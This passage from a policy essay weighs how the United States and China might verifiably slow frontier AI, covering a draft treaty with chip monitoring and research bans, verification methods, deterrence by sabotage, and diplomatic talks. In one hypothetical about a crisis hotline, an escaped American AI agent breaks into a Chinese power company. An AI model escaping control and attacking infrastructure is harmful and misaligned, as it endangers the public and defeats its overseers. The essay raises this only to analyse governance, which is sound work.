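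Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of secret research.

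Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. A country or group that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which could include sabotage or force. The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Before lifting them, governments might require researchers to show years of success in solving alignment problems.

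Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that a race would probably leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people, which they consider a greater threat to freedom.

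They also acknowledge that leaving the chips intact would allow a country to break the treaty quickly. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the AI they already use. In the draft, they accept the risk of a quick breakout to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but it has probably become less adequate since. The plan mainly controls training, and they warn that governments will also have to control how companies run their finished models once AI can do a large part of AI research. Those controls may already be necessary if Amodei is right that AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026.

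### Turning promises into claims that others can check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, is more cautious. It examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check, but doesn't propose limits. For example, nobody can verify a promise to develop AI responsibly, but inspectors might be able to verify that a certain data centre trained no model above a certain size in March.

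The paper discusses three ways to check such claims: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could include an inspector reviewing a lab's records. A proof might be a record of a training run, which another country could check by repeating part of the run. Infrastructure checks could use the chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues caution that these methods "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The researchers' cooperation is encouraging, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

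The United States and China could jointly develop methods for checking compliance, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says this Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control. In an AI version, engineers from each country could try to hide a small training run from the other's inspectors.

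### Better algorithms weaken limits on compute

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would need no approval under their treaty, could produce a model as good as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today.

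Small groups of chips would become more dangerous in the same way. Sixteen H100s need about two years to train a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After two years of improvements in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than three months.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need much less compute, and inspectors would have little warning.

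The treaty's members could lower the compute limits every year, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore reluctantly conclude that a long halt must restrict research too. Compute limits would slow algorithmic research somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

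The problem is more serious the longer the halt has to last. To gain two or three years for safety work, the two governments could start with a strict limit on compute and lower it as algorithms improved. A halt lasting decades would depend mostly on the ban on research, which is the hardest part of the treaty to check.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes an alternative that needs no treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use superintelligence to take control of the world. The state could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the rival's data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by racing. The paper calls this "Mutual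 Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require trust and might deter a government that would never admit inspectors.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, so a government might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas a saboteur has to act before the dangerous system is finished. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and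 bombing one in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

The threat may also encourage earlier attacks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. Americans may see a large lead as a safety margin, but it could make Chinese leaders think they are running out of time to act.

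Deterrence by sabotage still requires verification, since a government has to know what its rival is training and where. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on spies. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows members to disrupt a project if sanctions fail. The threat of sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort within an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### How to bring China in

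China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response reflects China's opposition to American efforts to contain its economy. He thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

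A freeze at current levels would be a poor offer to China because it would leave China behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for an agreement that both countries pace their development. Amodei likewise wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips.

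American export controls on chips give China something to bargain for, but they also give it more reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreigners to track. The controls can help bring about an agreement only if American leaders are willing to relax them in return for concessions.

Lifland suspects that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown alone could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees. He would pause American AI research and then negotiate a deal like the draft by Scher and colleagues or *AI 2040: Plan A*, his own group's proposal. If the talks failed, he would also look for ways to slow China down.

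An American pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would be risking its lead. China could use the time to catch up, and would then have less reason to negotiate. Lifland's plan limits this risk by ending the pause if China seems determined to race, but American officials would have to judge China's intentions correctly before their lead ran out.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later may be better. It argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because their American rivals would have less capable models. *America First* argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could set the pace alone.

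If Chinese companies make progress mainly by learning from American models, an American slowdown could last longer than their apparent lag suggests before Chinese companies caught up. But American companies would have to keep their best models secret, and Chinese companies could still improve on their own. This is a better argument for a cautious experiment with slowing AI development in the United States than for giving up on an agreement with China.

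### What governments have agreed so far

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed an AI "red phone" for emergencies, a shared definition of an AI security threat, and a working group on pacing. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States then announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

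A hotline could help in an emergency, though it wouldn't slow AI. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was an accident. Officials on both sides might also become more willing to discuss limits after exchanging information about a few real incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

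The United States and China have made slightly more progress before. According to the White House's written account of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in November 2024, both leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, with no way to check compliance.

Britain has proposed another route, through the G20 group of large economies, which it will lead in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact", which his office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

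The G20 includes the United States and China, and either might find a British proposal easier to accept than one from its rival. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member for breaking a promise. Of the compact's four subjects, independent checks would do the most to prepare for a slowdown, if members agreed on who the inspectors would be and what they could inspect. The outline sets no limit on compute or on the speed of progress.

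### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists think the two countries can make a deal even if they remain rivals. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable ways to slow development. Each government would need enough confidence that the other was also restrained, and inspections could provide it. AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, which could make compliance easier to check. Both governments also have a reason to agree, since neither would benefit from losing control of its own AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

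Sceptics think the two governments should work together on safety but not expect a slowdown. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in such cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. On this view, hotlines and common tests are worth having because neither side has to give up an advantage. China rejects a slowdown, Trump wants to win the race, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". The Cold War inspections took decades to negotiate, and AI, unlike missiles, can help to design its successors.

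The sceptics more accurately describe what these governments would sign today, but the optimists are right that this could change. Much of their disagreement is about whether leaders will come to fear AI more than they fear each other. In the earlier two-firm example, when the expected disaster was worse, each firm was willing to pause with less confidence in its rival. A serious accident could have the same effect on governments, and one scenario in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) begins after such an accident.

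Even after an accident, engineers would have to build and test reliable monitoring devices, and officials would have to find chips that had been spreading for years. If the two governments waited until they wanted a pause to start this work, they might be able to agree on one but not to verify compliance.
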